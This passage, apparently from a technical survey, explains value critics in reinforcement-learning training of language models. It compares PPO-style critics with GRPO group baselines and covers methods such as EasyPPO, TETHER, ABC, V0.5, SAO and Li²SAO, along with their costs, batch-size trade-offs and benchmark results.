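A critic trained only on finished responses learns their average reward. Suppose one policy finishes 50% of its attempts and gets 60% of those right, so it succeeds 30% of the time. Another finishes 10% of its attempts and gets 90% of those right, so it succeeds 9% of the time. If unfinished responses are removed from both the critic and policy updates, training favors the second policy. In an experiment on open-ended programming problems, the reward for finished responses rose while the share of unfinished ones approached 100%.

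The repair removes unfinished responses from the policy update but keeps them in the critic's training data. The critic then predicts 0.3 for the first policy in this example. That policy's finished responses earn 0.6 on average, so their average advantage is +0.3, which pushes the policy toward finishing.

This fix alone did not make training stable, because some prompts have much noisier rewards than others. For a prediction V in a given state, the average squared size of the critic's gradient is proportional to

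(V − E[R])² + Var(R)

where E[R] is the true value. As the critic improves, the first term shrinks and the second remains. The prompts with the most variable rewards then dominate the updates, although the critic may have little left to learn about them. The imbalance is worst when rewards can take many values, as in programming tasks that score how good a solution is.

EasyPPO divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its rewards. This gives prompts with widely varying rewards and prompts with similar rewards a more equal influence on the critic, without changing the best prediction for any state. EasyPPO also splits each batch of 512 rollouts into four equal parts and updates the critic on each part separately. Trainers usually shrink an update that is too large, which reduces the contribution of every rollout in it. After the split, one extreme rollout can reduce the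 contribution of at most 127 others.

EasyPPO computes the standard deviations from groups of 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt, so it loses one advantage of a critic, the ability to work from a single rollout.

Zhou and colleagues tested EasyPPO on 9-billion-parameter models with three kinds of task. Its best scores beat ordinary PPO's by 1.92 points on programming, 1.46 on AIME 2024 and 3.74 on questions that require searching. The difference in stability was larger, as EasyPPO did not collapse on any of the tasks and every other method collapsed on at least one. One of those methods was VAPO without its imitation loss, so the stability previously reported for VAPO did not hold in these settings.

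Most of these comparisons used one run per method. On the programming task, the researchers compared EasyPPO with PPO that had only the repaired filtering, using three runs of each. Two of the three PPO runs collapsed, and none of the EasyPPO runs did.

### Critics with extra information

Some critics fail because their task is too hard. To judge whether a number belongs in one cell of a Sudoku, a critic must determine whether the rest of the grid still has a solution, which is nearly the same as solving the puzzle. Venkatraman and colleagues make the task easier with what they call a *privileged value function*, a critic that receives information the policy doesn't.

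Extra information adds no bias to a baseline if it is independent of the next token, given the text so far. Any reference answer meets this condition, including the solved grid. The policy's other attempts at the same problem and their rewards also meet it, because the policy samples each attempt separately.

Neither kind of permitted information changes the true value of a state, because the solution follows from the prompt and the other attempts have no effect on how this one will continue. A perfect critic would therefore gain nothing from either, but they make the value easier for a real network to estimate.

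The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and λ = 1, so any benefit had to come from reducing noise. Reasoning Gym is a collection of generated puzzles. In CodeIO, the model predicts a program's output from its input or finds an input that produces a given output.

| Task | Attempts per prompt | Extra information for the critic | Ordinary critic compared with group average |
|---|---|---|---|
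| Reasoning Gym | 1 | Correct answer | No group to compare with |
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | Correct answer | Better |
| CodeIO | 4 | The other three attempts and their rewards | Slightly worse |
| Sudoku | 4 | Solved grid | Worse |

The privileged critic gave the highest training reward in all four experiments. Its improvement over the ordinary critic was largest in Sudoku and smallest in Reasoning Gym with eight attempts, and explained variance followed the same pattern. The CodeIO result is the most widely useful because other attempts are available even when a task has no reference solution.

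Qi and colleagues found that giving the critic the reference answers sped up training on a small dataset of 1,460 problems, but accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then fell. On the larger dataset of 40,300 problems, the answers improved training and AIME 2025 accuracy. Giving the critic official solutions also helped a little, although only about 7,300 problems had one. In a test where a language model graded open-ended responses against a rubric, showing the critic the rubric improved its predictions but not the policy.

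### Mixing a critic with a group average

An untrained critic can harm the policy early on, while a group average is usable from the first batch. Venkatraman and colleagues combine them in a baseline called TETHER:

b = (1 − ρ) · (average reward of the other attempts) + ρ · V(sₜ)

The weight ρ starts at 0, so training begins with the group average alone. After each batch, the trainer calculates which value of ρ would have predicted the rewards best and moves ρ toward it. The new weight applies only to the next batch, because otherwise the baseline would depend on the rewards it is subtracted from.

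Suppose the other attempts average 0.5, the critic predicts 0.8 after step A, and ρ is 0.4. The baseline after A is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. This weighting keeps some of the critic's information about the step and reduces the harm from a bad prediction.

TETHER achieved higher rewards than the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested: Reasoning Gym, CodeIO, Sudoku and formal mathematics proofs in Lean. It beat the group average on Reasoning Gym and the proofs, and matched it on CodeIO. On Sudoku it was below the group average, though by less than the ordinary critic was.

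ρ rose highest on Sudoku, even though relying on the critic alone worked worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that the critic eventually became good at predicting rewards, but that its early errors had already slowed the policy's learning. The critic had only 20 steps of pretraining in these experiments, so longer pretraining might have reduced the need for the mixture.

### Step credit that the final reward can correct

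With GAE, a trainer who wants to credit a good step within a failed attempt has to bootstrap, and then the critic's errors bias the update. Pan, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *ABC*, avoid this compromise. Their critic outputs an estimated advantage Â for every possible next token as well as an estimated value V̂. The trainer shifts the advantages so that they average zero under the policy. The update for the action at step t is

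(R − Σₖ≥ₜ Â(sₖ, aₖ) − V̂(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σₐ Â(sₜ, a) ∇π(a | sₜ)

The first part removes the part of the final reward that the critic accounts for, including the effects of later steps. The second part uses the critic's estimates to adjust the probabilities of all possible actions, not only the one the policy took. The terms with Â in the two parts cancel on average, so errors in the critic add noise but no bias.

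With exact estimates, the bracket at the first step of the failed attempt is 0 − (0.3 − 0.6 − 0.2) − 0.5 = 0. Only the second part remains, and it raises the probability of A by the right amount even though the attempt failed. In the earlier example with a single parameter, the update is exactly 0.15 every time, whereas an exact value baseline gave the same average with a standard deviation of 0.20.

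If the critic misses the slip, the bracketed term is no longer zero, and over many attempts the actual reward compensates for the critic's error. ABC therefore gives the step-by-step credit of λ = 0 without making the policy depend on the critic being right.

Pan and colleagues also show that an exact value can be a bad baseline. Suppose a policy with a single parameter chooses between two actions, picking the right one 90% of the time and earning a reward of 1 when it does. The update has a standard deviation of 0.03 without a baseline and 0.24 with the exact value of 0.9 as the baseline, because the baseline turns each rare mistake into a large update. But in their first measurements on language models, a value baseline reduced the variance of the gradient by about 30%. ABC reduced it further for two of the three models, but not for the third, where the critic made extreme errors in a few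 states.

The table shows accuracy averaged over four mathematics tests. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient without a baseline.

| Policy size | REINFORCE | Dr. GRPO | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 11.4% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| 1.7B | 26.0% | 28.4% | 29.4% |
| 4B | 35.9% | 40.2% | 40.4% |

ABC used about 0.8 million attempts, compared with 1.6 million for Dr. GRPO. The number of policy updates, 100 for ABC and about 6,000 for Dr. GRPO, overstates the saving because each ABC update used 8,192 attempts. ABC's 8-billion-parameter critic had also already trained on 8.2 million attempts by five Qwen3 base models, including the three that the policies started from. The method is most attractive to a developer who has a large stock of old attempts.

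Another test used the learned advantages directly, without correcting them with the reward. The critic was useful from the start, and the policy at first improved faster than with ABC. Later, the critic's errors slowed that improvement, and the policy fell behind.

### A value model that does not need retraining

Every critic described so far has to keep learning because the policy keeps changing. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen model instead. The model receives a new problem along with 256 problems the policy recently attempted and their results, and predicts how likely the policy is to solve the new one. As the policy improves, these examples change, so the predictions can change too.

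The frozen model can be wrong about unfamiliar problems, so the trainer checks each prediction V against the average reward of a few real attempts. Rewards here are +1 or −1. With k attempts and an average reward of r̄, the baseline is

b = w · r̄ + (1 − w) · V, where w = d / (d + 1/k) and d = max(0, (r̄ − V)² − 1/k)

Chance alone can contribute at most 1/k to the variance of r̄. If the squared difference between the prediction and the average is no larger than this, the trainer uses the prediction alone. For example, if the model predicts 0.8 but only one of four attempts succeeds, then r̄ = −0.5, d = 1.69 − 0.25 = 1.44, and w is about 0.85. The baseline is then about −0.31, close to the observed average. The trainer can also sample more attempts at such a problem, up to 16.

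Zhang and colleagues report that the method improved on GRPO and DAPO by over 10% across six mathematics tests, using a 4-billion-parameter model with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Even when fixed at four attempts per problem, it did better than GRPO with 16, using the same total number of attempts. With only one or two attempts per problem, training failed.

V0.5 is more like an improved group average than an ordinary critic, because it estimates the value of the prompt only and so still gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Its baseline also depends on the attempt's own reward, which makes it slightly biased. The researchers prove that the baseline's average error is at most 1/√k for k attempts, but this guarantee is weak, since with four attempts the limit is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

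### How large the tests were

| Fault | Repair | Largest policy in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Critic starts with biased or random predictions | Value pretraining or warm-up | 32B in *VAPO*; 122B in *T1*, without a matched comparison |
| Predictions stay flat within a response | Training on three or four tokens | 8B |
| Impossible predictions and magnified noise | Bounded output, raw advantages | 30B, with about 3B active |
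| Unfinished responses and uneven reward noise | Repaired filtering, weighted critic loss | 9B |
| Value is too hard to infer from the text | Answers or other attempts as critic input | 4B in *Le Critique* |
| Errors enter the policy through bootstrapping | Correction by the final reward (ABC) | 4B, with an 8B critic |
| Critic falls behind the policy | Frozen model that reads recent results | 4B |

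The repairs best tested at large scale are those that prevent training from collapsing. There is less evidence for repairing the fault that matters most to the case for value functions, which is that the critic's predictions may not change when a good or bad step happens. The repair for these flat predictions has results only up to 8 billion parameters and training responses of 8,192 tokens, and it helped much less at 8 billion than at 4 billion. The 122-billion-parameter critic had high explained variance, but that score doesn't measure whether its predictions changed at the right moments.

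## When a critic repays its cost

Repairs can make a critic more useful, but it still takes resources to train and run. GRPO needs no second model, so a critic is worthwhile only if it improves the policy more than using the same resources for extra attempts would. Whether it does depends on the task, the length of the attempts and how many of them go into each update.

### What a critic costs

A separate critic takes up memory and computing time. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building the value estimate into the policy. It reserves two tokens that the model never writes and uses the difference between their raw scores at the end of the text so far as the value. For a 1.5-billion-parameter agent trained on WebShop, removing the separate critic reduced peak memory from 139.1 GB to 89.6 GB. Across the paper's tests, peak memory fell by 15% to 36%, and on ALFWorld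 each round of training took about 23% less time.

The shared model came within two points of ordinary PPO's success rate, or exceeded it, on both tasks at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. GRPO scored 7 to 22 points lower than the shared model. But sharing is risky because learning values also changes the network that writes the text. The smallest model completed 80.5% of ALFWorld tasks before Liang and colleagues scaled down the targets for the value estimate, and 94.6% afterwards.

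Pretraining the critic takes additional compute. Wei and colleagues used about half a GPU-hour (one GPU running for half an hour) to pretrain a critic for short mathematics problems, but about 50 GPU-hours to pretrain one for agents that work in a Linux terminal. A developer needs to pretrain the critic only once for each starting model and can reuse it in later runs.

The engineering effort a critic requires is harder to estimate. Someone has to choose the critic's learning rate, number of updates and pretraining length, as well as the policy's λ. Several of the collapsed runs described earlier came from getting one of these choices wrong.

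### What a critic saves

GRPO has to sample several attempts at each problem to get a baseline, while a critic can provide one for a single attempt. With 512 attempts per update, PPO can therefore cover 512 problems, while GRPO with groups of 16 covers 32.

A critic can also save time in *asynchronous* training, where some GPUs generate attempts while others update the model. With a critic, each finished attempt can go straight to the trainer, whereas GRPO has to wait for the whole group. If seven attempts at a problem take five minutes and the eighth takes forty, GRPO can't use any of them for forty minutes. Meanwhile the trainer keeps updating the model, so the seven finished attempts come from an increasingly outdated version of it. In *synchronous* training, a critic doesn't save this time, because each update waits for the whole batch of attempts anyway.

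*Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed 500 steps of asynchronous training of a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, with 128 attempts per step.

| Method | GPUs for training and for generating | Mathematics | Mathematics with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight attempts per problem | 4 and 4 | 51.5 hours | 48.7 hours |
| GRPO, eight attempts per problem | 2 and 6 | 36.4 hours | 39.6 hours |
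| Critic, one attempt per problem | 4 and 4 | 31.8 hours | 35.5 hours |

With the same division of GPUs, the critic saved 13 to 20 hours. Most of that saving disappeared when GRPO got more GPUs for generating text, but the critic still saved 10% to 13% of the time. In plain mathematics, some of the remaining difference may come from GRPO's responses, which became the longest later in training. With Python, the critic's run finished first even though its responses ended up the longest.

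### PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

Earlier comparisons of the two methods mostly used a single *batch size*, the number of attempts in each policy update. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same rule for updating the policy and differed only in how they computed advantages. PPO used length-adaptive λ with α at 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5. A smaller α means the policy relies more on the critic.

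In the language-model runs, Qwen2.5-3B solved mathematics problems in one response of up to 4,096 tokens, and Qwen3.5-4B worked in a terminal for up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. The table gives the average score on five mathematics tests and on two sets of terminal tasks.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
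| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1% | not tested | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9% | not tested | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9% | not tested | 39.1% | 38.5% |

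PPO led with small batches but lost its lead at the largest ones. In mathematics, PPO with α = 0.1 fell behind GRPO at batch sizes of 1,024 and above, while the two versions that relied less on the critic stayed level with GRPO. On agent tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at a batch size of 512, but all three methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

Each mathematics score is an average of three training runs. Each terminal score comes from a single run, so its error estimate covers repeated testing of the same trained model but not any differences between training runs. Wei and colleagues also used only one starting model for each task.

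In mathematics, their critics also received the reference answer and a worked solution. For agents, they received the hidden tests and the correct final state of the files. A separate check suggests that the extra information hardly mattered in mathematics, where validation scores with and without it were within 0.9 points of each other at every batch size tested. A developer who rewards an agent with hidden tests can also give those tests to the critic, but there was no such check for agents, so it is unclear how well PPO would have done without them.

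The other runs trained small networks on two simulated control tasks. In Pendulum the network swings up a pole and balances it, and in HalfCheetah it moves six joints to make an animal run. Both tasks gave a single reward at the end. These tasks let Wei and colleagues change the number of actions while keeping everything else the same.

| Task | Actions per attempt | GRPO against PPO with α = 0.1 | GRPO against PPO with α = 1.5 |
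|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | Ahead from a batch of 4 | Ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | Ahead from 256 | Ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | Ahead from 65,536 | Level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | Ahead from 16 | Ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | Ahead from 4,096 | Behind up to 16,384 |
| HalfCheetah | 200 | Level from 256 | Behind up to 65,536 |

In Pendulum, GRPO needed a larger batch to match PPO as attempts got longer. The same was mostly true in HalfCheetah, the more complicated task. One exception was at 200 actions and α = 0.1, where GRPO matched PPO with a batch of only 256. Evidently, a critic's errors can cancel its advantage in long attempts if the policy relies heavily on the critic.

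### Measured in GPU-hours

At the same batch size, PPO takes more compute than GRPO because it also has to train the critic, so Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time that each run needed. For terminal agents, PPO with a batch of 128 and α = 0.5 scored about as well as GRPO with a batch of 512, and took 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. The 91 hours exclude the critic's pretraining, which took another 50. Adding all 50 to this one run gives 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total.

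Agents' attempts take a lot of compute, so it matters a great deal to need fewer of them. Generating text took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal runs. The estimates leave out the CPUs that run the agents' commands. CPU cost grows roughly in proportion to batch size, so including it would favor PPO with a small batch even more.

At a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched both versions of PPO while using 18% to 29% less GPU time. In mathematics, GRPO with a batch of 1,024 got the highest average of any run and used less GPU time than any run with a batch of 4,096. A developer with a large budget may therefore do better without a critic.

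Every terminal run had 200 updates, whatever its batch size. GRPO with a batch of 128 might have reached the same score after more updates, perhaps in less than 342 hours, so the comparison may overstate what the critic saved. On the other hand, the estimates leave out idle GPU time, including any time GRPO loses waiting for groups. The timings from Bai and colleagues include that waiting, which explains how training with a critic can need extra computation and still finish sooner.

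### Alignment and noise

Wei and colleagues attribute these results to how closely the direction of each method's update matches that of the true policy gradient. They measure this by the *cosine* of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Two numbers describe each method. The *alignment*, c, is the cosine between the method's average update and the true gradient. A critic that misleads the policy lowers c. The *noise scale*, ν, is the variance of the estimate from one attempt divided by the squared length of the average update. For a batch of B attempts, the expected cosine is about

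c / √(1 + ν/B)

The formula divides the average component of a batch's update along the true gradient by the root-mean-square length of the whole update. If μ is the average update, that component averages c‖μ‖. Noise adds length in other directions, so the root-mean-square length is ‖μ‖√(1 + ν/B).

When B is much smaller than ν, the expected cosine is close to c√(B/ν), so noise holds it down. When B is much larger than ν, the cosine approaches c and more attempts hardly help. PPO typically has the lower ν and GRPO the higher c. Setting their two expected cosines equal gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

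B* = (c_P² ν_G − c_G² ν_P) / (c_G² − c_P²)

Here P stands for PPO and G for GRPO. Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 400, while GRPO has c = 0.98 and ν = 4,000. (Dividing by each group's standard deviation can put GRPO's alignment slightly below 1.) Then

B* = (0.64 × 4,000 − 0.9604 × 400) / (0.9604 − 0.64) ≈ 6,800.

| Batch size | Expected cosine, PPO | Expected cosine, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
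| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 6,800 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

If the developer makes PPO rely less on its critic, raising PPO's alignment to 0.95 and its noise scale to 1,000, the crossover moves to about 46,000. Even beyond that point, GRPO's cosine exceeds PPO's by at most 0.03, which would be hard to notice in practice. This fits the results for α = 0.5 and α = 1.5, where the methods often ended level. If a longer task doubled both noise scales, B* would double too.

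The formula predicted the cosine accurately in the control tasks. The researchers estimated the true gradient from about two million attempts, then measured c and ν with batches of 65,536 and used them to predict the cosine for smaller batches. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. As attempts in HalfCheetah lengthened from 5 actions to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032.

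In HalfCheetah, PPO had lower alignment than GRPO in all 90 comparisons, but its critic gave it a lower noise scale in only 66. In the other 24, GRPO is better at every batch size according to the formula.

A developer can't easily use the formula to choose a batch size for a language model, because measuring the cosine requires a good estimate of the true gradient. Wei and colleagues tested the account only on control tasks. Language-model training also reuses attempts from slightly outdated policies, and its optimizer changes the direction of each update. Both weaken the link between the cosine and progress.

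### One attempt per problem for long agent tasks

A critic should save the most compute on long agent tasks, because each attempt takes a lot of compute and attempts vary widely in length. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method designed for these tasks. SAO samples one attempt per problem and sends it to the trainer as soon as it finishes.

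Without a group average, the policy depends entirely on the critic's baseline. SAO makes four changes to the critic's training and use:

- The critic gets value pretraining on a large set of attempts.
- The critic gets two updates for every update of the policy, so that it can keep up.
- Its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, stay frozen. These layers had caused most of the unusually large gradients in earlier tests.
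- The advantage calculation skips text that comes from tools. It treats the last token of one action and the first token of the next as neighbors.

SAO also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. In the mathematics runs, the current probability had to be between 0.7 and 6 times the original. Attempts in asynchronous training can be several policy versions old, and this masking keeps the outdated tokens from destabilizing the policy.

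The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. The model could run Python in the mathematics tests, and its task in SWE-bench Verified was to repair real software.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 84.2% | 54.8% | 76.0% | 55.8% | not reported |
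| GRPO with SAO's masking | 93.5% | 70.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% | 74.0% | 29.8% |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and the table gives its last scores before the collapse. Most of SAO's lead over ordinary GRPO comes from the masking, which GRPO can use too. When both used the same masking, SAO scored about 4 points higher in mathematics and 2.8 points higher in software repair. Their scores were similar at first, and SAO moved ahead after about 400 steps.

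Hou and colleagues then changed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| No frozen layers in the critic | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Average of the problem's last eight rewards instead of a critic | 79.8% | 55.3% |

The last row shows how much training with single attempts depends on a good baseline. Freezing the attention layers made a large difference on one test and almost none on the other, so its benefit is less certain. Hou and colleagues call large-scale pretraining of the critic essential, but they don't report how much data it took or how SAO performs without it.

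In another test, assigning one value to a whole turn instead of one to each token lowered the AIME 2025 score after 400 steps from 89.8% to 87.3% at best.

All of these runs used a batch size of 128. Wei and colleagues also found that PPO outperformed GRPO for agents at batch sizes in this range, and their results suggest that GRPO might have matched PPO here with a larger batch.

Sometimes a group of responses to the same request isn't available. A chatbot user, for example, normally reacts to only one response per request. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a language-model judge whose preferred writing style changed twice during training. The policy adapted faster when the baseline was a critic than when it was the average of the last 128 rewards, because that average still reflected the old preference for a while after each change.

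### Why GLM-5.2 moved to a critic

Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, used SAO to train GLM-5.2 for agent tasks. The model has 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active per token. Z.ai's announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), describes a model with a million-token context window for software projects that can take hours.

Earlier GLM models used GRPO, according to the news article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The developers of GLM-5.2 split long attempts into pieces that they could not easily average, so they switched to PPO with a critic.

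The splitting probably refers to the summaries that agents write when they run out of space in *CompactionRL*, the method from Li and colleagues that Z.ai also used for this model. One attempt might have two pieces and another four. A group average estimates the value of a starting point that all the attempts share, but each later piece starts from a different summary. The trainer could still compare the final rewards of whole attempts, but this would not show whether a particular summary left the agent in a good position. A critic can estimate the value at the start of every piece.

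GLM-5.2 scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 63.5 for its predecessor, GLM-5.1. The critic's share of that improvement is unknown, because Z.ai also changed the architecture and greatly expanded training on long coding tasks. The controlled comparisons of SAO with GRPO only cover models of up to 30 billion parameters. Z.ai has kept the method in GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, and SemiAnalysis lists SAO with compaction among the notable techniques of both models.

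### Without a pretrained critic

The critic that Hou and colleagues pretrained is not public. Bai and colleagues reproduced SAO without it, using a critic that started as a copy of the policy and trained for only ten steps before the policy began to learn. They compared this version with GRPO on mathematics problems, with and without Python.

The untrained critic slowed the policy's learning at first. After 100 steps, the policy's average accuracy on three years of AIME problems was 9.9 points below GRPO's without Python and 6.0 points below with it. Without Python, the gap grew to 11.1 points at step 200 but shrank to 1.7 by step 500, so a longer run might have closed it. With Python, the policy was 1.4 points ahead of GRPO by step 500.

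Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic adds little when the model writes a single response, because a group average already provides a good baseline, but that when the model uses tools, a critic can separate an early plan from a later mistake. That may be part of the reason, but VinePPO's sampling showed that single responses can also contain steps that matter a great deal, and the critic may have failed to detect them. It fell behind GRPO on plain mathematics even after its explained variance became positive, and a critic can achieve positive explained variance by predicting only how difficult each problem is.

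Their own method, Li²SAO, addresses this weakness. Training starts with a group of eight attempts at each problem, and the policy learns from the group average, as in GRPO. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict each attempt's reward minus its group's average, so judging the problem's difficulty no longer helps. An additional loss trains the critic to score successful attempts above failed ones. Once it can do this reliably, training switches permanently to one attempt per problem and uses the critic's estimates. The switch came after about 140 steps in both mathematics runs.

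The table shows the final scores. The software tasks are from SWE-bench Verified and used two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Critic from the start | Li²SAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18.8% | 63.6% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| Mathematics with Python | 15.4% | 61.8% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| Software, general model | 21.6% | 24.6% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Software, coding model | 49.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 54.2% |

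The critic without pretraining narrowly beat GRPO on all three agent tasks. Of the 500 software problems, it solved four more than GRPO with the general model and two more with the coding model. Li²SAO did best on every task, including the one where the critic alone lost to GRPO.

It was also the fastest method in the timing tests, at 28.9 hours for plain mathematics and 33.1 hours with Python. Its group phase came early, when responses were still short and waiting for the slowest one took little time. The same attempts trained both the critic and the policy in that phase, so the developer did not have to generate a separate set for pretraining.
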